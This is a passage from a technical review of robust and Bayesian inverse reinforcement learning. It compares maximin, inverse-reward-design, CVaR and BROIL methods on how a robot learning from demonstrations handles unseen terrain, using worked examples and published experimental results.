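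Over 100 runs, the maximin policy never entered the red terrain, and it used the other terrains in about the same proportions as the expert. The baseline sometimes drove over red terrain. In a second version, each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The maximin policy then kept farther from red squares. It still landed on them occasionally, but less often than the baseline.

These results show that the algorithm can apply the expert's preferences to a larger map while avoiding an unseen feature. They are weaker evidence that it needs maximin planning to do so. The random weight for red averages −0.5, which is no worse than the worst familiar terrain, so the baseline had little reason to avoid red in many of the runs. A stronger baseline with the weight fixed at −1 would probably have avoided red too. The researchers also kept only maps where the agent could plan a route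 to the goal under every reward in the consistent set.

The other experiment modified cart-pole, a standard control task in which a controller moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step. Huang and colleagues added a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right, each of which changed the reward while the cart was in its zone. Expert A had practised with only the blue block, which subtracted 2 points per step, and expert B with only the yellow block, which added 2 points per step. The agent faced both blocks without knowing how either affected the reward.

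With Expert A's policy alone, the agent stayed in a narrow range slightly right of the centre. It avoided the blue block, as the expert had, and also the yellow one, for which it had no evidence. With both experts' policies, it ranged further right and entered the yellow block. The theory predicts this for a feature that an expert used, but this is an easy case because yellow gave more reward than balancing the pole, so Expert B had a strong reason to be there. The agent used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, with no bound on its error here, so neither the exact nor the approximate theorem covers this result.

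One NeurIPS reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper asked for a comparison with Syed and Schapire's method and for cart-pole results without the blocks. Another said that readers could not replicate the results without knowing the number of experts and demonstrations and how close to optimal the experts were. The published paper states that the gridworld had one expert and a slack of 0.5, but for the number of demonstrations it only cites Syed and Schapire's analysis. It also argues that a direct comparison is impossible, because apprenticeship learning would need someone to assign a reward to the unknown terrain. That is a fair point about the 50 × 50 grid, but the researchers could have compared the methods on the expert's own grid, where their two-route example suggests that the policies would differ.

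### What the theorem assumes and promises

Reviewers also called the assumptions restrictive and doubted that the method would scale. The reward must be linear in the features. With one feature per terrain, a linear reward can't represent that one step of mud is harmless but ten in a row ruin the motors. The designer would have to suspect this problem beforehand and add a feature for long stretches of mud.

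The features must also be known in advance. Before any expert has driven near mud, the robot needs an entry for mud in its feature vector and a sensor that recognises it. If the sensor reports mud as dirt, the planner gives it the weight of dirt and the guarantee no longer holds.

The most demanding assumption may be that a solver is available at the deployment site. Planning a route through mud requires information about how the robot moves in mud, which the demonstrations don't contain either. Huang and colleagues say that the solver can be model-free, meaning it learns by trying actions instead of using a map. But it would then have to try those actions in the mud, or in a simulator that someone built without data from the training site.

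If these assumptions hold and the slack is large enough to include the true weights, the theorem guarantees the highest possible worst-case value, but not that the agent will stay off unfamiliar terrain. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues write that the trained agent "safely avoids states with potential negative effects", which is true of the gridworld with reliable moves but false of the robot in the route example. No weight in the paper goes below −1, so one reviewer was wrong to conclude that the agent avoids new features because they could be arbitrarily bad. Whether the agent avoids an unseen feature depends on how much reward it would lose by taking a detour under the worst weights. Detours are usually short on a grid where only a fifth of the squares are red.

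### Robust inverse reinforcement learning since 2018

Later researchers have questioned both what the worst case should cover and how to measure it. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) applies worst-case planning to the environment instead of the reward. As Lazzati and Metelli describe it, the method picks the policy that loses least under the worst transition probabilities in a set around the expected ones. It therefore addresses uncertainty about how the wheels behave in mud, but not about how much mud affects the reward.

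Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that planning for the worst reward makes agents too cautious. In their example, a car that meets an unknown object in the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern faces little risk. Maximin planning can express this difference only through the set of allowed weights. Their alternative assigns probabilities to the rewards and lets the designer choose how much average performance to give up for protection against bad cases.

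Lazzati and Metelli also plan for the worst case, but they measure how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each reward, and they minimise the largest shortfall. On the route example, this gives a different answer from the maximin policy. The long way round falls short by up to 6.5 (if dirt is bad and mud is pleasant), and the muddy route by up to 8 (if dirt is pleasant and mud is bad). The best mixture takes the muddy route about 45% of the time. If the designer rules out rewards that make dirt pleasant, the muddy route's largest shortfall drops to 2 and the best mixture takes it about 76% of the time.

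The largest shortfall also shows when the feedback is too uninformative for any policy to be acceptable. In an experiment by Lazzati and Metelli, six pieces of feedback were consistent with a difference in value between two policies of anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82; the true difference was 0.39. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have had twice that worst-case error, without reporting how large the error might be.

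Measuring loss this way makes the computation harder. For a fixed policy, w·μ is linear in w, so the adversary in the maximin game has an easy problem. The shortfall also includes the value of the best policy under w, which is a maximum of many linear functions, so it is convex. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the adversary must then maximise a convex function, which is hard in general. They also show that without limits on the weights, every policy's worst shortfall can be infinite, and they note that it is unclear what bias the usual limits of −1 and 1 introduce. They propose planning with an average of the consistent rewards instead.

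Work in 2026 still uses sets of rewards, though not always to plan for the worst one. Kim and colleagues use the combined set from several imperfect experts to recover a reward that explains good behaviour, and test the method on gridworlds and on fine-tuning language models. They also prove that two standard ways of fitting a single reward to all the experts can stay wrong by a fixed amount even when the data determine the set almost perfectly. But fitting a single reward is still the textbook approach. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a search for the reward parameters that best explain the expert's behaviour.

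## Putting probabilities on the possible rewards

A planner that prepares for the worst reward consistent with the expert's choices gives an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one. Bayesian reward inference instead assigns each reward a probability and updates it using those choices. The robot can then weigh a small chance that mud is ruinous against the certain loss from a detour. But the designer has to supply the starting probabilities, and the expert's choices usually don't change the ones for mud.

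### Prior, expert model and posterior

The designer begins with a prior P(w), a probability distribution over reward weights that expresses what they believe before seeing any drives. They also need a model of how the expert chooses. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard one, a noisily rational expert who takes action a in state s with probability

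P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the highest expected total reward available under w after taking a in s, and the sum runs over all actions b. The number β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and at a very large β the expert almost never errs. Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded choices D gives the likelihood P(D | w), and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

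P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) P(w).

An odd choice by the expert lowers a reward's probability without ruling the reward out, so the designer has to set β instead of a slack. In gridworld tests, Bajgar and colleagues found that slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, their method did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than they really were.

At the training site, the expert takes the dirt with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(6d − 4g))). Suppose the designer sets β = 1, knows that d = −0.5, and thinks g is equally likely to be −0.2 or −1. The expert would take the dirt 10% of the time if g = −0.2 and 73% of the time if g = −1. After the expert drives over dirt once, the designer's probability that g = −1 rises from 50% to 88%, and after three drives over dirt it exceeds 99%.

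The likelihood has the same value for every mud weight u, so if the prior treats u as independent of the other weights,

P(d, g, u | D) ∝ P(D | d, g) P(d, g) P(u),

and the posterior for u is exactly the prior for u. Mud's probabilities can move only if the prior links mud to something the expert did face. If the designer believes that mud is always exactly as bad as grass, for instance, the first drive lowers the average weight of both from −0.6 to −0.90. The drive supplies the evidence about grass, and the designer's belief carries it over to mud.

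A robot that maximises its expected reward under the posterior only needs the average weights. At the start of the route example, the penalty is 1 per step of dirt and either 1 or 50 per step of mud. If p is the probability that the mud penalty is 50, the muddy route scores −6 − 98p on average and the longer route scores −10. The robot should therefore cross the mud if p is below about 4%.

Many designers would want more caution than that. One common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst cases, say the worst tenth. At p = 2% the muddy route averages about −8, but its worst tenth averages −25.6, so a robot that maximises CVaR goes round. It crosses the mud only if p is below about 0.4%. A worst-case planner would go round for any p above zero. All three rules depend on p, which the robot can't estimate from the expert's drives.

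### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward by hand also leave things out. If the designer of the wheeled robot had only dirt and grass in mind, they might write weights of −1, −2 and 0, with mud getting the 0 only because they never thought about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat such a reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but only for behaviour in the training environment.

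Call the written weights w̃ and the true ones w. Let μ(w̃) be the feature expectations of a robot that pursues w̃ at the training site. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·μ(w̃)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·μ(v)) dv adds up the same quantity over every reward v the designer could have written. The posterior is then proportional to P(w̃ | w) P(w), as before, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. At a site without mud, weights of (−1, −2, 0) and (−1, −2, −50) lead to identical driving. The robot therefore learns nothing from the 0 that the designer wrote for mud.

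The normaliser Z(w) is hard to compute because each v inside the integral requires solving a separate planning problem. One approximation is to sample some possible rewards, plan for each, and add up the results. The other replaces the integral over rewards with one over trajectories ξ, using Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β, where φ(ξ) holds the feature totals of trajectory ξ. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with simulated demonstrations. The algorithm computes how a robot with the written reward would behave at the training site, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers the reward from them. Trusting the designer more increases the number of simulated demonstrations, but none of them include mud.

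### Lavaland

The experiments used a gridworld called Lavaland, in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. On the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava. The robot sampled weights from the posterior and planned for the worst sample at each step, measuring rewards against the average features of the training map. In a preliminary comparison, choosing the worst sample at each step worked much better than choosing one for the whole route. A single sample would have to give pessimistic rewards for every kind of terrain, and a limited set may not include such a sample.

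Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their inverse-reward-design robot with one that took the written reward literally, measuring the share of runs in which each touched lava. They published the shares as a bar chart without giving the values. In the simplest condition, each terrain, including lava, had its own feature, and the written reward's weight on lava was arbitrary. The literal robot sometimes drove through the lava, while the inverse-reward-design robot avoided it.

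In a second condition, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed during training, so the training map couldn't show how much weight to give each one. On the test maps, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The cautious robot therefore preferred squares that both sensors identified as the target, and it was misled by the lava less often than the literal robot.

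These conditions favor the method, because a designer who forgot about lava probably wouldn't have built a lava feature. The harder conditions had no such feature. Instead, each square produced 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer's intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of those three terrains. Lava produced combinations of numbers that the training map had not, and sampled rewards that assigned similar values to dirt and grass could assign different values to lava. The robot avoided lava about as well as it had with a lava feature.

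In the other version, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the designer defined the reward in terms of those labels. All the methods did worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava square as the target, and the literal robot would then head for it. Inverse reward design was also harder because it still fitted a reward that was linear in the 50 numbers, but the behaviour it had to match came from a robot that planned using labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. It had to find a linear reward that roughly reproduced the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. Finding the reward was much easier with raw observations.

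Caution was also easy in Lavaland because lava covered only one square in twenty, so the robot could usually find a route much like those on the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

### A test with a human driver

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to recorded drives, with no written reward. The setting resembles the route example. A person steered a simulated ground robot through part of a village, keeping almost entirely to asphalt and off the grass. That part of the village had no mud, but the test routes did.

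Each of the three terrain weights could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 possible rewards. Ellis and colleagues computed the posterior probability of each reward. To give the robot a single reward to plan with, they then chose one value for each weight based on its entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and here it runs from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all values equally likely). If a weight's entropy was at least 0.99, the robot used the lowest value, −2. Otherwise it used the posterior average.

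The experiments used two priors. The first was uniform, except that it excluded rewards with three equal weights, because these would make any behaviour look optimal. The second was a Dirichlet prior, which lets the designer express a preference among terrains in advance. The baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a single set of weights to the drives by following a gradient.

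| | Maximum entropy | Uniform prior | Dirichlet prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on asphalt | 0.567 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weight on grass | −0.304 | −0.258 | −0.687 |
| Weight on mud | 0.000 | −0.687 | −1.253 |
| Entropy for grass | – | 0.974 | 0.759 |
| Entropy for mud | – | 0.981 | 0.797 |
| Time in mud, scenario 1 | 31.2% | 20.9% | 6.2% |
| Time in mud, scenario 2 | 17.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Time in mud, scenario 3 | 89.9% | 0% | 0% |
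| Path length, scenario 1 | 327.0 | 335.8 | 343.4 |
| Path length, scenario 2 | 267.2 | 436.0 | 431.0 |
| Path length, scenario 3 | 465.0 | 454.6 | 492.6 |

The baseline preferred mud to grass. Since no drive involved mud, the gradient for mud was always zero, and its weight stayed at the starting value of 0 while the weight on grass fell. In scenario 3, the robot spent 90% of its time in mud as a result. Both Bayesian versions avoided mud completely in scenarios 2 and 3. In scenario 2 this was expensive, since the path under the uniform prior was 63% longer than the baseline's. In scenario 3 the uniform prior gave a path that was slightly shorter. (These are averages of five runs each, with perfect terrain labels from the simulator and a map collected beforehand.)

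Ellis and colleagues attribute the low weights on mud to its high uncertainty, but their figures don't support this. Mud's entropy was 0.981 under the uniform prior and 0.797 under the Dirichlet prior. Both are below the 0.99 threshold of the rule for uncertain terrain, so the rule didn't apply, and both mud weights are posterior averages.

Under the uniform prior, mud's average weight is close to what the robot would have used without any drives. The four allowed values average −0.5, and the reported figure is a little lower, −0.687, because of the excluded rewards. The posterior was almost certain that asphalt had weight 1, so the exclusion ruled out grass and mud both having weight 1, which made that value less likely for mud. The drives affected mud's weight only through this exclusion. If grass would otherwise have had a 44% chance of weight 1, mud's average comes to −0.687 and its entropy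 to 0.981, as reported. This calculation divides the entropy by log 4, whereas the paper's formula divides by log 64, which would cap every entropy at a third.

A stricter threshold of 0.95 would have given both grass and mud −2, so the robot would have lost whatever it had learned about grass from the drives. Only a threshold between 0.974 and 0.981 would have singled out mud.

The robot avoided mud mostly because of the prior the researchers chose in advance. With the same drives, mud's average weight would have been above 0 if the allowed weights had run from −1 to 2. Switching to the Dirichlet prior, also without changing the drives, nearly doubled the penalty on mud and cut the time in mud in scenario 1 by about 70%. The baseline's starting values also act as a kind of prior, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that different values might have kept the robot out of unseen terrain.

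### What replaced small lists of rewards

Listing every reward works for three terrains, but ten terrains with four possible values each would give over a million rewards, and a reward learned from camera images can't be described by a short list of weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead samples the space of rewards, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir used it in the original 2007 work on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their method had to solve a planning problem for each new candidate reward, and MCMC still works poorly on high-dimensional problems. Ellis and colleagues rejected it, partly because of the computation and partly because entropy is hard to interpret for continuous weights.

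Variational inference is faster. It chooses a simple family of distributions and adjusts the parameters until one of them is close to the posterior. The method of Bajgar and colleagues, called QVIRL, applies this to the Q-values instead of the rewards. A neural network outputs an average and a spread for each Q(s, a), along with information about how the values are correlated. The rewards then follow from

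R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)],

where s′ is the next state. Going from Q-values to rewards takes one step, whereas going from rewards to Q-values requires planning.

In tests on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, with five short demonstrations in each, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. The intervals of AVRIL, the main earlier variational method, contained it only 52% of the time, so AVRIL was badly overconfident. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, scoring about as well as a strong method that learns a single estimate.

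One of their examples closely resembles the robot's problem at the mud. The agent knows the reward of every square except one, whose reward has a prior average of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which doesn't settle whether crossing that square is worthwhile. The agent values crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2 when it plans with the posterior average, so it crosses. When it plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and it goes round.

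Cautious planning helped less on the random gridworlds. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, switching QVIRL from average-case to CVaR planning raised its score in the worst tenth of cases from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered its score under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. With a nearly exact MCMC posterior, the gain in the worst cases was somewhat larger, from 59.9 to 62.1. This suggests that QVIRL's approximation is weaker for the unlikely rewards that a cautious planner depends on than for average ones.

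Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, tested cautious planning on a full-size off-road vehicle. They used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to train a neural network on about four hours of expert driving. For each patch of ground, the network outputs a probability distribution over costs instead of a single cost. On a snowy 1.4 km course, the vehicle met traffic cones, which were not in the training data. It headed through the cones when planning with average costs, but left the trail and went round them through the grass when planning with CVaR. Over the whole course, CVaR reduced collisions from two to none and safety-driver interventions from two to one, while the average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 metres per second.

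These counts are too small to show much on their own. The method also isn't fully Bayesian, since it has no explicit prior over rewards. The network spread its probabilities widely for the cones, but nothing guarantees that it will do so for other unfamiliar inputs. Triest and colleagues call the uncertainty estimate rudimentary and suggest a more principled treatment for unfamiliar conditions.

### Choosing a prior for what the expert never met

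A uniform prior over weights can still strongly favour some behaviours. Suppose d is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 0, and u anything from −1 to 1. Crossing beats the long way round whenever 2u > 6d, which has a probability of 92% under this prior, before the robot has seen any drives. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that when every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, some policies can have a higher probability of being optimal than others, so choosing this prior means assuming something about what the expert will do.

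Their paper on reward centroids avoids this bias by averaging the consistent rewards under a prior that makes every deterministic policy equally likely in the expert's environment, though not necessarily in a new one. For an expert who never errs, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action in a visited state and 0 for any other action there. In an unvisited state, every action gets 1/A, where A is the number of actions. With five actions, a step in an unvisited muddy state would get 0.2, which is more than the agent would get for departing from the expert's action in a visited state. The paper's algorithm for a noisily rational expert instead gives any state missing from the data the lowest reward on its scale. The reward for the muddy state would therefore depend on how the designer thinks the expert makes mistakes.

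The prior can also link rewards by similarity instead of treating them as independent. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, describes the usual form, a Gaussian process, in which inputs that are close together tend to have similar rewards. Evidence about soft, wet dirt would then shift the probabilities for mud. But the designer has to decide what counts as close. For the game Pong, Bajgar and colleagues set by hand how much small image patches, motion and overall layout should count when comparing two screens. They also warn that QVIRL trains its posterior only where it has data, and recommend adding states from outside the demonstrations, such as those the agent reaches on its own.

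Information about mud can also come from sources other than the expert. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) describes a system that learns from videos of people how risky each part of a scene is, based on the regions they avoid and the detours they make. Its prior comes from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text. That training data probably includes plenty of examples of mud, so the prior could assign mud a high risk even if nobody in the videos went near any. If that estimate is wrong for a particular wheeled robot, recordings from a site without mud won't correct it.

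## Why worst-case planning sometimes enters unseen terrain

A planner that assumes the worst about mud may still drive through it. In the route example, the maximin policy does so because the muddy route scores −5 at worst, while the long way round scores −7.5.

### The avoidance condition

Both routes include 4 steps of dirt, so only the other steps affect the choice. Going round adds 6 steps of dirt, and crossing adds 2 steps of mud. The penalty is at most 0.75 for a step of dirt and 1 for a step of mud, and one weight vector in the consistent reward set (d = −0.75, g = −1, u = −1) gives both maximum penalties. The detour therefore adds a penalty of up to 4.5, while the mud adds at most 2.

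The same argument works for any detour that replaces m steps of unseen terrain with n extra steps of covered terrain. Let c be the worst cost per covered step, C the worst cost per unseen step, and s the number of covered steps that the routes share. If some reward in the set has both worst costs, the long route scores −(s + n)c at worst and the short one −sc − mC. The agent avoids the unseen terrain only if the long route's score is higher, which means

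n·c < m·C.

With c = 0.75, C = 1 and two steps of mud, the robot takes a detour of 2 extra steps but not one of 3.

The designer chooses C, because the demonstrations put no limit on how bad mud is. The usual limit of −1 fixes the scale of the weights, but here it also means that mud can be at most a third worse than the worst possible dirt. If the designer let the mud weight go below −2.25, the robot would go around the mud.

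The value of c comes from the expert. Suppose a second driver, who has also never seen mud, takes 10 steps of dirt to avoid 2 steps of grass. With ε = 0.5, d can't be below −0.25, so the 6-step detour loses at most 1.5 in reward and the robot goes round the mud. Villin and colleagues request demonstrations where they expect to get the most information relevant to new environments, which might be one way to find such a driver.

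More slack has the opposite effect. At ε = 2, the worst dirt weight falls to −1 and the longest detour the robot will take falls to one extra step. A designer who trusts the expert less therefore gets a robot that crosses more readily.

The consistent set includes a reward that makes crossing much worse than going round. With d = −0.02 and u = −1, mud is 50 times as bad as dirt, so crossing scores −2.08 and going round scores −0.2. But −2.08 is higher than −5, so this reward doesn't affect the maximin decision. The planner uses the reward that gives the lowest total, and under that reward all driving is heavily penalized.

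### Rewards need a reference point

An expert's choice is evidence about how much better one route is than another, but not about how good either route is. Suppose we subtract an amount b(w) from every route's score under each reward w. The best route under each reward stays the same, as does the route with the best average score over all rewards. But the route with the best worst-case score can change, because b(w) may be larger for some rewards than for others.

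Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the problem to rewards being relative rather than absolute, and illustrate it with a choice between two actions in the planning appendix to their work on inverse reward design. If the designer shifts the features so that the second action's are all zero, that action scores 0 under every reward. Unless every reward favours the first action, its worst score is negative, so the planner picks the second. If the designer instead shifts the features so that the first action scores 0, the planner makes the opposite choice.

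Language-model training has the same problem. Developers often train several reward models on people's comparisons between responses, then use the lowest of their scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that comparisons determine these scores only up to a constant for each prompt. If these constants differ between models, the minimum is meaningless. To fix this, the paper adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero, which gives all the models a common reference point.

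Dirt is a natural reference point for the robot. Subtracting d from the reward at every step gives dirt a score of 0 and mud a score of u − d, which is −2 at worst (when d = 1 and u = −1). The long way round then scores 0 and the muddy route scores −4 at worst, so the robot avoids the mud.

But a detour of a thousand steps on dirt would also score 0, as would never leaving the start. Subtracting d at every step takes more from long routes than from short ones, so it removes the penalty for driving along with the uncertainty about that penalty. The designer would have to add a separate penalty for time, and its size would determine how long a detour the robot accepts.

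### The planning appendix of inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose how often to apply the worst case. Given a set of sampled weights, the robot can take the minimum once for each trajectory ξ,

max_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ),

or separately at each step,

max_ξ Σ_t min_w w·φ(s_t).

Suppose one sample gives mud −1 and gravel 0, and another gives mud 0 and gravel −1. A route with one step of each scores −1 by the trajectory rule and −2 by the step rule. The step rule is more conservative because the worst-case sample can differ from step to step. It is also easier to plan with, since each state has a fixed pessimistic reward.

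Huang and colleagues suggest that inverse reward design may plan too pessimistically. But the step rule wouldn't keep the robot out of the mud in the route example, because a single weight vector already gives the worst values for both dirt and mud. Both rules therefore score the routes at −7.5 and −5.

The appendix then compares three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Its features become zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain. If the robot starts on dirt, this is the same as scoring every step relative to dirt.
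- **The training features.** The average features from the training environment become zero, so the robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- **The other trajectories.** The planner subtracts b(w) = log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ, which reflects how much reward is available under w. A trajectory's score is then the log-probability that a noisily rational agent with weights w would choose it.

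The last of these is closely related to the shortfall that Lazzati and Metelli minimise. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is close to the largest exponent, so b(w) is close to the score of the best route under w.

The table shows each route's worst score in the route example under these and other reference points. The preferred route is the one with the higher score.

| Scores measured against | Long way round | Through the mud | Preferred route |
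|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −7.5 | −5 | Mud |
| Dirt, at every step | 0 | −4 | Long |
| The long way round | 0 | −8 | Long |
| The muddy route | −6.5 | 0 | Mud |
| The expert's 6 steps of dirt | −3 | −4 | Long |
| Both routes, by the log formula | −6.5 | −8.0 | Long |

In the preliminary Lavaland comparison, the average training features worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the maps being similar enough that, despite the lava, the robot could usually find a route much like those available in training. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

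Using an average over several terrains as the reference can also penalise longer detours, which using dirt alone cannot. Suppose the reference is 60% dirt and 40% grass, the proportions of the two training routes combined. A step of dirt then scores 0.4(d − g), which is about −0.17 at worst, and the muddy route scores about −4.17 at worst. The robot avoids the mud if the dirt route is shorter than 25 steps. That limit depends on how much grass was at the training site, so it's hard to defend as a judgement about how far the robot should go to avoid mud.

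### Balancing the average against the worst cases

Brown and colleagues propose Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), a compromise between average-case and worst-case planning. It measures bad cases by their conditional value at risk (CVaR), usually under a Bayesian posterior over rewards.

Let X be a policy's score, which is uncertain because the reward is. The value at risk, VaR_α[X], is the highest score that the policy reaches with probability at least α. For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of the scores at or below that threshold:

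CVaR_α[X] = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α[X]].

At α = 0.9, conditional value at risk is the average over the worst tenth of cases. Value at risk does not measure how bad those cases are, and finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard.

A posterior in practice is a list of sampled rewards, and the threshold may fall in the middle of a group of identical scores. Brown and colleagues therefore use a definition that works for any distribution:

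CVaR_α[X] = max_σ ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) ),

where (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which the score falls short of σ, or 0 if it doesn't. Take the earlier case in which the muddy route scores −6 with probability 98% and −104 with probability 2%. The best σ is −6, the average shortfall is 0.02 × 98 = 1.96, and dividing by 0.1 gives 19.6. The CVaR is therefore −25.6.

BROIL chooses the policy π that maximises

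λ·E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ)·CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)],

where R is the uncertain reward and ψ is the measure of performance. At λ = 1 only the average counts, and at λ = 0 only the bad cases do. In the example above, the muddy route averages −7.96 and the long way round always scores −10, so the robot crosses if λ is above about 0.88.

The measure ψ can be absolute, meaning the policy's expected total reward, or relative, meaning that total minus the expert's under the same reward. Both versions are linear programs. A laptop took about two minutes to find a policy for a grid of 3,600 squares, not counting the time to sample the rewards, which can take much longer.

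Brown and colleagues first tested the absolute version without an expert, on the problem of when a factory should replace machine parts. The cost of leaving an old machine alone was low on average but had a small chance of being very high. The policy never replaced parts at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Giving up a little average performance greatly improved the worst 1% of cases.

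### The red-and-white grid

The experiment most relevant to the mud used a small grid of red and white squares with an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration kept to white squares and left through the exit, so red is an avoided feature in the terms used here. The demonstration gave the agent some evidence that white was better than red, but didn't show how much better. It also didn't cover the top right of the grid, where a shortcut to the exit crosses red.

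Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set α = 0.95. With λ = 0, the absolute version's policy took the shortcut through a red square. Some of the worst 5% of rewards gave white squares a very low value and red squares only a slightly lower one, so a longer route over white was also risky. The avoidance condition applies here too, but with an average over bad cases instead of a single worst case.

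The expert-relative version avoided red at low values of λ. A reward that penalises white squares also lowers the expert's total, so the agent's longer route over white compares less badly with the expert's. The worst 5% of rewards therefore tend to be those that penalise red. At higher values of λ, this version also took the shortcut. At λ = 1 the two versions are equivalent because the expert's total doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

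Brown and colleagues also tested a maximin method, the linear-programming form of apprenticeship learning that Syed, Bowling and Schapire published in 2008. Its policy always avoided red, but the method tried to match the expert's feature totals exactly, which made the policy so random that it sometimes took a long time to reach the exit.

The route example shows how matching the expert can lead a robot into unseen terrain. Measured against the expert's 6 steps of dirt, the long way round scores −3 at worst and the muddy route −4. But a robot that takes the muddy route two-thirds of the time averages exactly 6 steps of dirt, so the dirt weight cancels out and the guarantee improves to −1.33. This improvement comes from matching the expert's dirt total, which isn't a good reason to drive through mud.

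The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method, which assumes that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. Brown and colleagues removed this assumption, so any difference from the expert's totals counted against the agent. If the designer had specified that white squares were bad, the method would not have penalised the agent for crossing fewer of them than the expert did. The researchers also scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, with no true reward to check against, so BROIL scored better partly because it was optimised for the measure used to judge it.

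### Continuous control

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and a known map. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward, and finds the threshold σ for the bad cases. It then adjusts the policy to improve performance, giving each reward r_i a weight of

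P(r_i) · (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if r_i is among the bad cases, or λ if not).

With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, a reward among the bad cases counts 21 times as much as an equally probable reward outside them. The extra scoring takes computation but no extra driving.

The expert-relative version differs only in which rewards count as bad cases. The expert's total doesn't depend on the policy, so it drops out of the adjustment.

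In a navigation task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal near grey regions of uncertain value. Entering a grey region was worth 5 points on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. At high values of λ the robot drove straight through the grey regions, at 0.45 it partly avoided them, and at low values it avoided them almost entirely. Training was less reliable close to λ = 0, where the policy scored lower on average and had a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

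A robot-arm task tested a truly unseen feature, a region of the tabletop that none of the demonstrations entered. The method received five comparisons between these demonstrations. In the test environments, the region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The posterior weight on the region ranged from −1 to 1. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, that the arm spent in each place.

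| Method | In the unseen region | At the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Planning with the single best-fitting reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Planning with the average reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

These results come from three training runs per method and vary a lot between episodes, but the difference in the unseen region is large. The best-fitting reward and the average reward both gave that region a positive weight, although the expert data contained no evidence about it.

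PG-BROIL used absolute scores here and still avoided the unseen region, unlike the robot at the mud. This is probably due to the choice of features. The reward had one feature for the target and one for the unseen region, so every other position scored 0 under every reward. This made ordinary space the reference point, and moving through it only took time that the arm could have spent at the target. In the navigation task, the penalty for ordinary ground was likewise known. If the scores for familiar ground had also been uncertain, either agent might have taken more shortcuts.

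### Too cautious or too bold?

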